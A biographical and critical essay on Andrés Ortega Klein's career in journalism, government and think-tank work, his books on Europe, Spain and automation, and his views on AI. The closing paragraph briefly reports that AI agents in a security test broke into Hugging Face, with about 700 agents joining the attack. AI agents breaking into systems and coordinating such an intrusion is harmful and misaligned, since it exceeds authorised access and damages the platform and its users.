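# Andrés Ortega Klein: from El País to the Elcano Royal Institute and independent writing

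## Journalist, government adviser and magazine editor

Andrés Ortega Klein (Madrid, 1954) is a Spanish writer and analyst of international affairs. He has worked as a journalist at the newspaper El País, twice run a policy unit on the Spanish prime minister's staff, directed the Spanish edition of the American magazine Foreign Policy and held a research post at a Madrid think tank. He has also written several books and a novel. He has a first degree in political science from the Complutense University of Madrid and received an MSc in international relations from the London School of Economics in 1979.

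Most of the dates come from two author notes: the Elcano Royal Institute's *Andrés Ortega*, from the think tank that employed him, and The Globalist's *Andrés Ortega*, from a magazine that publishes his articles. Put together, they give this record:

- 1979: MSc, London School of Economics
- 1989: adviser to the Spanish foreign minister
- 1994–1996: director of a policy unit in the Prime Minister's Office, under Felipe González
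- 2004–2008: director of Foreign Policy's Spanish edition
- 2008–2011: director of the policy unit again, under José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero
- 2014–2022: senior research fellow at the Elcano Royal Institute

The list omits El País because neither note gives dates for his years there. The Globalist describes him as a "long time" commentator and editorial writer for the paper, so he probably worked there for much of the time before 2004 when he did not hold a government post. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Andrés Ortega* still presents him as a serving Elcano fellow, but he left that post in 2022.

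### Reporter, editorial writer, columnist

El País first appeared in May 1976, a few months after Franco's death, and soon outsold every other Spanish daily. Ortega was its correspondent in London and Brussels, and he also wrote editorials and columns for it. Biographical notes tend to list these three jobs together in one line, although readers can learn very different things about his views from each.

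An editorial writer drafts the unsigned articles that state a newspaper's position, so only the pieces Ortega signed can count as his own views. He may have written a given El País editorial on NATO or the European treaties and agreed with every word. He may equally have lost the argument in the morning meeting and then written up the other side's case, which is an ordinary part of the job. Readers couldn't tell which from the printed text.

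Even a signed article does not always express Ortega's own views. A correspondent who signs a news report vouches for its accuracy, for example that he was in the room and that the minister used the words quoted. If Ortega reported from Brussels that a government opposed a proposal, that did not mean he opposed it himself.

Government work makes the same difficulty worse, because almost everything a political adviser writes appears under someone else's name or never appears. Luis Ortega (1991), a different person with the same surname, is a professor of administrative law who ran a department of the prime minister's staff from 1983 to 1987. In *El Gabinete del Presidente del Gobierno*, he praised his former colleagues for persevering in such "responsible and anonymous" work. Andrés Ortega spent about five years in that kind of job, in addition to his time as an editorial writer, so he has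 less writing under his own name than the length of his career suggests.

### The foreign ministry and González's staff

Ortega's first government post was at the foreign ministry. The Elcano Royal Institute lists him as adviser to the minister, then Francisco Fernández Ordóñez, in 1989. The Global Solutions Initiative calls him a "counselor" at the ministry, which could suggest a diplomatic rank. Elcano's more precise description is of a political job close to one minister.

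In 1994 he moved to the staff of the prime minister, Felipe González. Spain's constitution calls the prime minister the President of the Government. The "Cabinet" (Gabinete) of the Presidency is the prime minister's staff of advisers, though an English reader would expect the word to mean the council of ministers.

González had reorganised this staff in December 1989 by a royal decree published in the official gazette, the BOE (1989). The decree set up eight departments: Institutional Affairs, Economy, Social and Labour Affairs, International, Education and Culture, Analysis, Defence and Security, and Studies. Each department head ranked as a director general, two steps below the Cabinet's director, who ranked as a secretary of state.

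Analysis and Studies were thus separate departments. Both author notes list Ortega as director of the "Department of Analysis and Studies" in 1994–1996, but when he signed an article during that term, he gave his title as director of the "Departamento de Estudios". The combined name appears in a later decree (BOE, 2004), four years before he returned. The simplest explanation is that his biographies use the title of his second job for both.

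The 1989 decree does not describe the Studies department's work. It says only that Cabinet members were to carry out the tasks their director assigned them, along with whatever the prime minister or his deputy asked for. By Luis Ortega's account, the Cabinet in practice had one of the narrower remits among comparable offices in Western democracies. It did not run public services, handle relations with parliament or the press, or keep the prime minister's diary. It helped to coordinate the government only by advising the prime minister, so its usefulness depended on how much information it received from the ministries.

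Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo, González's predecessor, wrote in his memoirs that González had surrounded himself with experts who copied the ministries on a small scale and kept watch on the ministers' work. He called this a scheme of distrust. In an article that is partly a defence of the staff he had worked on, Luis Ortega rejected the charge and argued that most Western democracies have similar arrangements.

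Ortega's first term ended no later than 10 May 1996. On that day González's successor, José María Aznar, abolished all eight departments, including Ortega's job, and replaced them with five new ones in the BOE's *Real Decreto 838/1996, de 10 de mayo* (1996).

### An article signed in office

One text from those years carries his name. Early in 1995 he wrote a long survey of Spain's foreign and security policy in 1994 for *Relaciones exteriores de España*, published by CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre on international affairs. He signed it with his government title, and it shows quite well what an official can and can't say in public.

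Its main argument is that Spain was turning towards a more national view of European integration. Ortega said this was not a dramatic break and that other member states were going through something similar. In his account, Spain had always defended its interests in Brussels but now did so more openly. He attributed the change to Spain's having completed its entry, distinguishing between arriving and being there.

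His evidence was the negotiation over letting in Austria, Sweden, Finland and Norway, which he described as extremely hard. The first fight was over the blocking minority, the number of votes needed in the Council of the European Union to stop a decision taken by qualified majority. In a larger union with a higher threshold, Spain would need more allies to block anything. Spain resisted, with Britain as its main supporter, and in March 1994 the governments settled on the Ioannina compromise. The threshold rose to 27 votes, but if a proposal drew 23 to 26 votes against, the members would first go through a period of reflection and conciliation. Ortega noted that the arrangement was temporary and had only put off a deeper reform of the voting system, which he thought looked unavoidable.

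The other fight was over fishing, where Spain had obtained a promise that it would fully join the common fisheries policy in 1996, earlier than planned and without discrimination. After Norwegian voters rejected membership, some governments tried to go back on the promise. Spain threatened to withhold ratification of the whole enlargement and got what it wanted at the end of the year, at five minutes to midnight, as Ortega put it.

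He tells these as success stories, and he worked for the government that had fought the battles. A critic of González would have asked how much goodwill the threats lost Spain. Ortega acknowledges that Spain suffered some damage in the fighting, but he doesn't elaborate.

Elsewhere he was franker than one might expect of a member of González's staff. He wrote that the old domestic consensus on foreign policy had ended because Spain had either met its aims or outgrown them, and that government and opposition now disagreed on several points. He also judged that domestic politics had weighed on foreign policy more in 1994 than in any other recent year. González's government was in serious difficulty, and political trouble at home had forced it to postpone some important trips.

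The article's discussion of security focuses on Bosnia, where the United States announced in the autumn of 1994 that it would stop enforcing the arms embargo. Ortega argued that this had opened a serious rift in NATO and given new value to the Western European Union, then the Europeans' own defence organisation. He thought the episode might be a turning point for European defence. Spain had troops in Bosnia but no seat in the contact group, which was made up of Russia, the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Ortega complained that the group left much to be desired "from the Spanish point of view".

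The wording of that complaint is typical of the article. Much of it describes events from Spain's point of view, with supporting quotations from the prime minister and the foreign minister. On the Mediterranean, for instance, Ortega describes Spain's case for dialogue between the Algerian government and the radical Islamist opposition, and concedes that by the end of the year the idea seemed to have reached a dead end. He then makes a good point, in the minister's words, about a contradiction in Spanish society, which wanted to help North African countries but keep out their products.

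This signed article needs more care than an ordinary column. It is fair to cite it for Ortega's analysis of Spain's position in 1995, and the remarks on domestic politics look like his own judgement, since no spokesman would have volunteered them. Where he defends a government decision, he was doing his job, and we can't tell from the passage whether he would have defended it as a private citizen.

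### Foreign Policy in Spanish

From 2004 to 2008 Ortega directed the Spanish edition of Foreign Policy. The clearest account of its purpose comes from its successor, the magazine esglobal. According to Revistas Culturales' *esglobal*, a directory entry, esglobal was published by FRIDE, a Spanish think tank on international relations, which suggests that FRIDE also backed the edition Ortega ran. The entry calls esglobal the heir of Foreign Policy in Spanish and describes its aim as an alternative way of producing and spreading ideas in a field traditionally dominated by "Anglo-Saxon" thinking. The magazine was to cover politics, economics, culture and society in a lively style without technical language.

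If the earlier magazine shared that aim, it was meant to be more than a translation. A Spanish edition of Foreign Policy that only carried American articles would have strengthened the dominance it was supposed to offset. It needed its own writers, and it needed to cover questions that looked different from Madrid or Latin America than from Washington.

Ortega's editorship is of limited use for tracing his opinions, for much the same reason that unsigned editorials are. An editor chooses subjects and commissions writers, and a good one prints articles he thinks are wrong. The magazine's contents in those years show what Ortega found worth discussing. His own book on power from the same period, *La fuerza de los pocos* (2007), is a much better source for what he believed.

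### The policy unit again, under Zapatero

In 2008 he left the magazine and went back to the prime minister's staff, under José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero. The unit was now called Analysis and Studies. After winning re-election, Zapatero reorganised his office through the BOE's *Real Decreto 525/2008, de 21 de abril* (2008), which gave the Cabinet four departments headed by directors general: Institutional Affairs, International Policy and Security, Analysis and Studies, and Education and Culture. A separate Economic Office, also under the Cabinet's director, had two more.

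A longer decree that summer, the BOE's *Real Decreto 1370/2008, de 1 de agosto* (2008), set out the Cabinet's duties. The Cabinet was to give the prime minister political and technical information and advise him on whatever matters he chose. It was also to follow the ministries' plans and activities so that he could coordinate them, assist him on economic policy, and do anything else he asked. Each department was to carry out these functions "in its specific field".

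The decree specifies the field of some units, such as the department for economic policy, which was to write studies and reports on tax, budgets, finance and employment. It names Analysis and Studies without describing its field.

As head of Analysis and Studies, Ortega had a general brief, though some accounts wrongly describe the unit as responsible for international analysis for the prime minister. International policy had its own department and director general, and a special ambassador handled the preparations for Spain's presidency of the European Union in 2010. In the 1990s, Studies was likewise separate from International and from Defence and Security. The Globalist's English name for the unit, "Policy Unit", fits its general brief. An office in Downing Street has the same name, and Luis Ortega's survey of foreign models mentions a British unit that analysed policy over the medium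 and long term.

The common account may be partly right about Ortega's own work. He had been a foreign correspondent and had worked at a foreign affairs magazine, and the only article he is known to have signed while in the Studies department was about foreign policy. Zapatero is unlikely to have hired him and then kept him away from the subject. But Ortega's brief was general, so he could have worked on much else, and three years of following all areas of government policy make his later turn to writing about technology and employment less surprising.

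When Zapatero's government revised the structure in July 2011, in a decree in the BOE (2011), it lowered the rank of the head of Education and Culture but left Analysis and Studies unchanged. The Socialists lost the general election in November, and on 23 December the new conservative prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, ended Ortega's appointment through the BOE's *Real Decreto 1834/2011, de 23 de diciembre* (2011), with the customary thanks for services rendered. The dismissal was routine, because a director of Analysis and Studies serves a particular prime minister and, as Luis Ortega explains, Spanish political advisers have left office with the people who appointed them since a decree-law of 1977.

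### Can a former adviser be an independent commentator?

Ortega's government work can be held against his journalism, because a commentator who has served a government has past decisions to defend and, if he would like to serve again, a reason to go easy on the people who might appoint him. Ortega worked for González and later returned to government under Zapatero, both Socialist prime ministers. Readers of his journalism between 1996 and 2008 could have known about his work for González, but not that he would work for Zapatero.

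The nature of the job makes the objection stronger. Luis Ortega lists the traits that distinguish a modern political staff from the older kind of consultative body. One of the first is that the staff is not independent of the authority it serves and represents only that authority's interests. He meant this as a virtue, and it is one in an adviser, but a columnist needs to be independent.

Against this, his author notes at Elcano and The Globalist both list his government posts with the years, so readers can make their own allowance. The dated posts overlap by no more than the year of a handover, so they don't suggest that he edited the magazine while advising the prime minister. His experience also helped readers, because someone who has watched a blocking minority being negotiated from inside the government will usually explain it better than someone who has read the communiqué. How much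 weight the objection deserves depends on whether readers know who is writing. They know who wrote a signed column, or can easily find out, but a reader of El País could not have known that a former member of González's staff had drafted an unsigned editorial about González. If there is a real problem in Ortega's case, I'd expect to find it in the unsigned editorials.

His first article for The Globalist, "The Tale of the Two Spains", appeared in November 2012, less than a year after he left Zapatero's staff. Its summary line blames the financial crisis for splitting the country into a Spain that works and one that doesn't, without mentioning the government that had managed Spain's response to the crisis. The omission may not reflect loyalty to Zapatero, since editors often write summary lines and many economists with no ties to him described Spain in much the same way in those years.

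## Books on Europe, power and Spain

Ortega published at least five non-fiction books before he began writing about robots. One is about NATO, one is about Europe, one is about the power of small groups, and two are about what went wrong in Spain.

### NATO and "the reason for Europe"

El País published Ortega's *El purgatorio de la OTAN* ("The Purgatory of NATO") in 1986, the year Spaniards voted in a referendum on whether to stay in the alliance. Corchado Rincón and Sanz Díaz (2000), in *La Alianza Atlántica*, surveyed fifty years of Spanish books on NATO. In their account, Calvo-Sotelo prompted many more such books in 1981, when he turned Spain towards NATO and broke the parties' consensus on foreign policy. Much of this was popular writing that tried to win readers for one side. They describe Ortega's book as a balanced analysis of the alliance's condition, its strategy and relations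 among its members. This praise is only one sentence in a long bibliography, but it fits the book's subtitle, "elements for a debate".

El País-Aguilar published Ortega's next book, *La razón de Europa*, in Madrid in 1994, according to the French defence ministry's library catalogue, which lists it at 251 pages, including a 21-page bibliography. The Globalist also gives 1994, but the Elcano Royal Institute gives 2004. A reader who accepts Elcano's date would take the book as a response to events that came after it. In 1994 the European Union had twelve members and the single currency was still a plan. By 2004 Spain was using the euro and ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, were joining.

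A catalogue entry doesn't show which reason for Europe Ortega gave, but the title contains a clue. *Razón* also appears in *razón de Estado*, reason of state, the doctrine that a state has interests of its own and may act on them. In *Europe's Sovereignty Fever*, a 2020 article for The Globalist, Ortega wrote that Europeans had to think about "the reason for Europe" in the way they think about the reason for the state or the national interest. If he meant the same thing in 1994, he was claiming that Europe has an interest of its own, separate from its members' motives for joining, but this is a guess based on two phrases written 26 years apart.

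### The power of the few

Ortega was editing Foreign Policy's Spanish edition when he published *La fuerza de los pocos* (2007). By then his subject had moved from states to people who bypass them. *The power of the few*, his English essay for the website openDemocracy, shares the book's title and probably condenses its argument.

Ortega's "few" are people who share an identity or a belief but live too far apart to matter much in any one place. His examples include migrants who watch television from their home countries, religious movements, nationalists and radical fringe groups. He starts from identity, arguing that people no longer define themselves by their work or, with some religious exceptions, by what they consume. They still need to differ from one another, so cultural differences matter more. Globalisation strengthens the desire to be different by making daily life more alike. He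 cites an example from the Tunisian writer Abdelwahab Meddeb, in which Egyptians searched harder for something of their own as they adopted American habits of consumption, and the same media encouraged both.

Satellite channels, websites and text messages then let scattered people find one another with fewer editors, parties or clergy in between. Ortega calls this the "napsterisation of politics", after Napster, a service whose users copied music straight from each other's computers. He says minorities that join up in this way become masses but not majorities. Finally, he argues that neither states nor anyone else governs globalisation, which leaves room for the few to act.

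His main example is Madrid in March 2004. Bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people three days before a general election. The government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA while evidence pointed to jihadists. On the eve of the vote, when Spanish law forbids campaigning, people forwarded text messages calling for protests. The Socialists won, and Zapatero became prime minister.

Ortega also counts the 12 million people who demonstrated after the bombings, which weakens his example, because the government itself had called those marches and a chain of text messages isn't needed to explain them. The protests on the eve of the vote, which drew thousands, fit his thesis much better, though the protesters were mostly ordinary voters angry with their government rather than a minority with its own identity. Ortega does distinguish strangers who connect in huge numbers from small groups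 who connect until they are many, but he doesn't ask whether both have the same kind of power. A crowd can bring down a president, as one did in the Philippines in 2001, and then go home. Hizbollah, another of his examples, had a website in English, but it also had a militia and seats in the Lebanese parliament. Ortega spends much of the essay showing that small groups can reach a global audience, and offers less evidence of what they can make a state do.

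Some later work supports Ortega. Laura Loaeza Reyes, reviewing Moisés Naím's *El fin del poder*, reports Naím's evidence that minorities increasingly give the orders. In 2012 only four of the 34 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had a government with a parliamentary majority, and armed "micropowers" were challenging the largest armies. But the parliamentary figure is weak support, because a small party in a coalition has leverage whenever larger parties need its votes, with or without the internet.

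González-Bailón and Pérez Colomé come closer to Ortega's point in *Los altavoces son algorítmicos, pero la voluntad es humana*. According to the publisher's summary, they argue that active minorities shape what people see, believe and share online more than the technology itself does. They are less concerned about another of his worries, that people who choose their own news would withdraw into their own beliefs. They think this happens only sometimes, and that algorithms radicalise people much less than most of us suppose.

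The claim about states has held up worst, and Ortega's own later journalism for The Globalist is good evidence of this. In 2017 he wrote about China's system for censoring and manipulating social media, and in 2021 about the surveillance equipment behind Myanmar's coup. By 2023 he was describing how states try to control their diasporas, which he had included in his essay among the groups strengthened by new media. The few did gain reach, but governments, which also had police and budgets, then learned to use the same networks.

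### What happened to Spain

In April 2012, seven months before "The Tale of the Two Spains", Ortega and Ángel Pascual-Ramsay published *¿Qué nos ha pasado? El fallo de un país* ("What Has Happened to Us? The Failure of a Country"), which discusses Zapatero's government at length. The book draws openly on Ortega's second period in government. He and Pascual-Ramsay say they lived through the crisis in the Department of Analysis and Studies. They describe its job as strategic, forward-looking analysis across disciplines, which is more than the decrees ever specified. They warn that their position there may have distorted their view. They used some of the department's analyses in the book but relied mainly on public sources and avoided anecdote.

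They diagnose failures of the economy, society, the Socialist party, and the wider world Spain had counted on, above all Europe. The economic part is the most precise. Three pieces of luck had let Spain put off reform. Entry into the European Community in 1986 brought markets and investment, the euro brought cheap credit, and immigration brought cheap labour. The euro did the most damage. The European Central Bank's interest rates suited a stagnant Germany but were far too low for Spain's inflation, so families borrowed to buy homes and firms invested in projects that would have lost money at a suitable rate. Mortgage lending grew by an average of 20% a year between 2000 and 2007, and household debt rose from 31.1% of GDP in 1995 to 85.8% in 2009. Spaniards saved too little to finance this themselves, so the banks borrowed abroad. When foreign lenders took fright after the summer of 2007,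 the country had little to fall back on.

Ortega and Pascual-Ramsay say that Zapatero's economic team had identified the imbalances by 2004 but did too little, too slowly, for reasons they call understandable but not justifiable. The boom was bringing down unemployment, Spain's worst social problem, and few politicians would stop it. Businesses making record profits resisted most strongly. Ortega and Pascual-Ramsay also blame a lack of competition, and borrow an example from Pedro Solbes, Zapatero's finance minister. Spain has thousands of bars and almost anyone can open one, yet the bars in any given neighbourhood all charge the same for a small beer and raise the price together.

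Ortega and Pascual-Ramsay list three faults that Zapatero himself admitted. He recognised the crisis late, delayed reforms because he expected it to last about a year, and failed to explain the spending cuts of May 2010 to the public. They reject the popular story that an incompetent, improvising government sank the country, calling it too simple to be true.

Two former advisers to that government had an obvious interest in saying so. Their figures support them on the main point, since household debt was already climbing in the 1990s under governments of both parties. They are less convincing when they also blame citizens who enjoyed the boom and looked away. They concede that many Spaniards earned low wages throughout, and it is hard to see what those people could have done about mortgage lending.

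The same year Ortega published his first novel, *Sin alma* ("Without a Soul").

He returned to Spain's problems with *Recomponer la democracia* (2014) ("Putting Democracy Back Together"), written in collaboration with Agenda Pública, a political analysis website. In the opening chapter, Ortega thought the political system was preventing the economy's recovery because it could not produce the agreements that deep reform required. He therefore disagreed with the many people who wanted to fix the economy first and politics later. He traced the fault to the system's early success. To protect the new parties, which were fragile after Franco's death, the designers of the democracy gave party leaders a great deal of power. The parties grew strong, but the leaders kept that power and new people could not get in.

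In *Recomponer la democracia* Ortega warned that if the parties did not change, citizens would change them. This was a good forecast. Podemos, a new left-wing party, launched in January 2014, and in the December 2015 general election it and the liberal Ciudadanos together took about a third of the vote. He was less accurate when he listed the absence of populism among Spanish democracy's achievements, even with the qualification "at least for the moment". The founders of Podemos drew openly on theories of populism, and the party won five seats in the European Parliament in May 2014.

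### From a republic to a power

Ortega had more reservations about Europe by then. Generations of Spanish reformers had repeated the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's line that Spain was the problem and Europe the solution. *Recomponer la democracia* keeps the line and adds "but only in part". It argues that EU membership is still the best spur to reform, but that European help will be scarcer and that the Union is hollowing out national democracy without creating a European one to replace it. Ortega had seen this happen while on the prime minister's staff. In the 2012 book, he and Pascual-Ramsay complained that a Union under conservative leadership had forced a Socialist government into decisions its own voters could not understand.

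A few months later, Ortega and the German political scientist Ulrike Guérot proposed a remedy in *For a European Republic* (Guérot and Ortega, 2014), which appeared in El País and on openDemocracy. They argued that Europeans could choose their politicians but had little choice of policies, because the policies that counted were European and a European election was only a sum of national ones. That left voters between populists and technocrats. Guérot and Ortega wanted to drop the old goal of a United States of Europe and treat the Union as a republic of citizens, with political choices that cross borders and a European Parliament that can propose laws itself. They answered the objection that Europe has no single people by arguing that history and policy make a people, so Europe could still become one. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves open who would make the policies in the meantime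 and with whose consent.

By 2020 his emphasis had changed. In *Europe's Sovereignty Fever* he calls the Union militarily dependent on the United States and, in practice, a digital colony of American data companies and increasingly of Chinese ones. He wants Europe to recover its ability to act, and sets a target of at least two European companies among the world's ten largest by the end of the Commission's term. He doesn't mention the Parliament, which was so important to him in 2014. He finds the fashionable talk of European sovereignty rather shapeless and thinks "autonomy" might be the better term.

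The Globalist adapted the article from Ortega's column for the Elcano Royal Institute but dropped a passage that explains his view of integration, so the original is the better guide to that view. In the original, *Europe's 'sovereignty fever'*, he says that members share their sovereignty when they integrate and should collectively end up with more of it. He then takes up the historian Alan Milward's thesis that integration had strengthened the member states. Ortega writes that this is "no longer so true", so Europe has to move on to a "truly European dimension" and rethink integration for purposes other than the original ones.

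He still believed that Europe is a political body with a common interest, and that its governments were failing to serve it. In 2014 he wanted to give citizens more control over the Union, and in 2020 he wanted the Union to have more control over its dealings with Washington, Beijing and the markets. These aims can conflict, since a Union that acts faster abroad may consult its citizens less, and he doesn't say which he would put first. His tone about national vetoes also changed. In his 1995 survey he counted Spain's threat to block an enlargement over fishing as a success, but in 2020 he listed the unanimity rule, which makes such threats possible, among the obstacles to a European interest.

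## Technology and AI: the Elcano years and after

Ortega joined the Elcano Royal Institute in 2014, the year of *Recomponer la democracia* and the proposal for a European republic. The institute, a private foundation in Madrid dating from 2001, studies international affairs from a Spanish point of view. Ministries and large companies sit on its board. According to The Globalist, his remit there was technological transformations and global governance. He left in 2022, and the institute now lists him as a "Former Senior Research Fellow" with 313 articles on its site.

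Technology was Ortega's research field, but he also continued to write columns on foreign affairs. He published nine columns in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Global Spectator* series between 30 October 2018 and 8 January 2019, one every Tuesday except over Christmas. Only two were mainly about technology. One discussed a proposal by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, for a "contract for the Web" to keep it free and open. In the other, Ortega argued that globalisation and the technological revolution had become inseparable and that both should centre on people. The other seven covered subjects such as Brexit, the radical right and the French "yellow vest" protests.

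His work on China combined the two interests. European Sources Online's catalogue listing, *Ortega, Andrés*, includes two Elcano texts from 2018 on technological cooperation between Spain and China, a comment with Mario Esteban in August and an analysis under his own name in September. A year later he told Palacios (2019), in an interview for the Peruvian newspaper Perú21, that he now worked mainly on "geotechnology", his word for technology's impact on society and geopolitics. He expected the United States to stay ahead in the near future but thought China's numbers and its level of education and research would make it unstoppable. The first half of that forecast has held, since American companies still make the strongest AI models, but China has come close. According to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), a Chinese model leads among those that anyone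 can download.

The policy paper *Industrializar la digitalización* ("Industrialising Digitalisation") dates from Ortega's last year at Elcano. The institute lists its presentation among his events, but that doesn't establish that he wrote it. With no author named, its proposals shouldn't be quoted as his.

### The march of the robots

In 2016, two years after Ortega joined Elcano, Alianza Editorial published his *La imparable marcha de los robots* ("The Unstoppable March of the Robots"). The Globalist dates the book to 2017, but Elcano gives 2016, as do library and press records from the time.

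Ortega's premise in *La imparable marcha de los robots* is that machines are rapidly taking over human tasks and that this will change work, health care, war, morals and personal relations. Salvador Otamendi Fudio, reviewing the book in Nueva Revista, described it as a map of robotics for general readers, with a great many statistics. Ortega was sure of the direction of change but much less sure of its effects on employment, including whether new jobs would make up for the repetitive and manual ones that disappeared, and whether people with little schooling would suffer most or the middle classes would lose too. Otamendi Fudio concluded from the book that such questions were hard to answer and that each new product made forecasts go out of date sooner.

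Ortega's main proposal was a new social contract in which people and machines cooperate so closely that technology becomes part of us. Otamendi Fudio noticed that the idea was slightly transhumanist (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology) and expected it to please some readers and frighten off others. Ortega also complained that very few countries or companies had comprehensive plans for the effects of automation, and that schools still prepared children for the economy of the past. Spain sold some robot components but was far behind Japan.

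Some economists doubted that technological change was so dramatic. The best known, Robert Gordon, argues that recent inventions have raised productivity less than electricity or the combustion engine did. A 2017 essay in Letras Libres cited Ortega's book and dismissed Gordon, pointing to the vertigo that ordinary citizens felt. This is a weak answer, since people can feel dizzy about a change that hardly shows in the statistics.

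In 2019 Ortega was in Lima as curator of *Nosotros, robots* ("We, Robots"), an exhibition whose guide, from the Mexican science museum Universum, covers topics from emotional ties with robots to cyborgs. He told Palacios that automation would eliminate an estimated 20% to 21% of jobs, but he gave no country or date, so nobody can check the figure. He also cited the World Economic Forum's expectation that more jobs than that would appear in activities not yet known.

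He advised young people to study science, mathematics, technology and engineering, and to expect to relearn throughout their lives. But he didn't think programming would become as basic a skill as speaking or writing, because it was itself being automated. This view was unfashionable in 2019, when many governments were adding coding to the school timetable, but he was right. Decrypt reported in October 2026 ("Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...") that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

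### A pause, and then a tax question

In July 2020 Ortega and Federico Steinberg, an economist at Elcano, called for a pause of about two years in automation that replaces workers, although Ortega had earlier called the advance of automation unstoppable. Their proposal, *Por una pausa temporal vinculada al COVID-19 en la automatización* (Ortega and Steinberg, 2020), exempted technology that helps people work better or does what no human can.

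Ortega and Steinberg reasoned that the pandemic had raised unemployment and given employers a new motive to automate, since machines don't fall ill. Even if the total number of jobs later rose, the workers who lost theirs could rarely fill the new technological posts and would have to choose between worse pay and no job. They also argued that populism had done best where jobs were most exposed to automation. They therefore wanted governments, employers and unions to agree on a pause in automation, nationally and through the International Labour Organization, and to spend part of the recovery money on retraining. They also hoped to discourage rich countries from bringing factories home, because automated factories would create few jobs there and the poorer countries they left would lose jobs. They noted that two years of the Trump presidency had brought only about 145,000 jobs back to the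 United States.

The proposal had two serious problems. Ortega and Steinberg admitted that it isn't always possible to separate technology that replaces workers from technology that helps them. Software that lets one clerk do the work of three helps that clerk and replaces the other two. They also wanted everyone to agree to the pause voluntarily, which would have rewarded any country or company that kept automating. Negotiating a worldwide agreement could easily have taken longer than the two years the pause was meant to last. Governments never adopted the pause, but unemployment across the rich countries had still returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by early 2022.

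In *AI: From Employment to Jobs*, an article for Agenda Pública, Ortega (2023) admitted that discussing the decline of employment might seem audacious while companies were short of workers. He argued that employment as we know it arose with the industrial revolution, after slavery, serfdom and guilds, and could shrink or disappear in turn. People would then do a variety of jobs, or more precisely tasks, for several clients. He stressed that the best research looks at which tasks machines can do rather than at whole occupations.

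The figures he cited are too small to support so large a conclusion. One was a World Economic Forum forecast of 69 million new jobs and 83 million lost ones over five years, a net loss of 2%. Spain lost about one job in six after 2008, yet employment survived as an institution. He also cited research by Carl Benedikt Frey and two colleagues, who found that robots displaced 32,328 British workers between 1993 and 2015 and that competition from China displaced 21,109. The robot figure is larger, but it amounts to only about one British worker in a thousand over 22 years.

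His point about which tasks would be automated next was better. The Forum had lowered its expectations for the automation of manual work and raised them for reasoning, communication and coordination, which Ortega called "very middle class" strengths. In 2016 he had written about robots, but by 2026 the fastest advances were in software for office work. There is still no sign of the general fall in employment he thought possible. A record of more than 22 million people had jobs in Spain in 2025. Employment could still fall later, and the total doesn't show whether many people have moved into worse work, which was his other worry.

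He ended the article by asking whether "the machines and the programmes", or in other words capital, would pay for the welfare state. The distinction matters because a tax on robots needs a legal definition of a robot, which would be difficult for a factory arm and practically impossible for a spreadsheet, while governments already tax profits. Fuenmayor (2025), in *Imposición sobre el trabajo*, put employees' income at 49% of Spain's national disposable income in 2023, so a large shift from wages to profits would cause a budget shortfall unless taxes shifted too. An essay in the magazine Telos (2026) goes further than Ortega did, arguing that machines should pay taxes and that there is no alternative to a universal basic income. In June 2026, Pérez-Barco (2026), in *¿Llegará la IA a pagar impuestos?*, reported a warning from Bill Gates that countries might have to change their tax systems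 within five years.

### "Artificial, yes; but intelligence?"

Later in 2023 Ortega published *Artificial, sí; pero ¿inteligencia?* in TELOS, which belongs to the foundation of the telephone company Telefónica. The piece is mainly about generative AI, systems that produce content such as text and images from patterns learned in large amounts of data.

Ortega begins by noting that intelligence has no agreed definition. ChatGPT replies as if it were a person, he writes, but it doesn't know what it is saying, that it is talking to a human, or even what a human is. He calls it a statistical intelligence that finds correlations, not explanations, and borrows the linguist Emily Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots". He takes from the writer Simon Winchester the idea that knowledge is information someone has processed, put in context and understood. By that standard, machines share information and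 can help people reach knowledge, but have no knowledge themselves.

This is now wrong as a claim about what AI can produce. In "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through and understood an AI system's proof of a long-open conjecture in quantum computing. The theorem limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one on most random inputs. A proof shows step by step why a statement must be true, which even a strong correlation cannot do.

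Ortega could answer that the machine still doesn't know what it has proved. The proof doesn't refute that answer, but he offers no test that would settle the question. He also concedes that people understand less and less of what happens inside these systems and have a long way to go in understanding the brain.

He distinguishes just as sharply between existing AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Existing AI, he says, serves specific purposes. AGI would do everything people do and soon more, and, like children, it would learn from more than masses of data. He criticises people who treat the move from one to the other as gradual progress, "when they are two very different things". He wrote that AGI did not exist, but added "yet?" and told readers to stay alert. He also wondered whether humans were the wrong comparison.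 Combined with robotics and biology, a strong AI might do things that people had never imagined possible, and we might not understand it.

He was right that AGI did not exist in 2023, and some of the people building it still speak of it as something to come. In "'It's Soon'" (October 2026), the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it within two to three years. Ortega's division between AI for specific purposes and AGI looks weaker. His examples of specific purposes include writing, translating and coding, yet one model could already do all three when he wrote. Progress since then has been gradual and uneven. OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79%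 of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. These figures make it hard to say where the difference in kind would begin, though they don't show that more of the same will lead to AGI.

His most urgent warning is about autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. He calls them an "imminent danger", though he thinks they could also be very useful and even creative. According to the article's summary, most people will be working for an agent, not a human, in the next few years. In the text, this is an estimate by Matt Schlicht, who had written a beginner's guide to agents and gave a range of two to five years. Ortega may not have written the summary, but he repeated the estimate without questioning it.

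Schlicht's period runs from 2025 to 2028, and so far people mostly direct AI agents, not the reverse. At OpenAI, for example, researchers hand tasks to agents. But agents have already proved dangerous. In a July 2026 security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 700 agents had joined it ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026).

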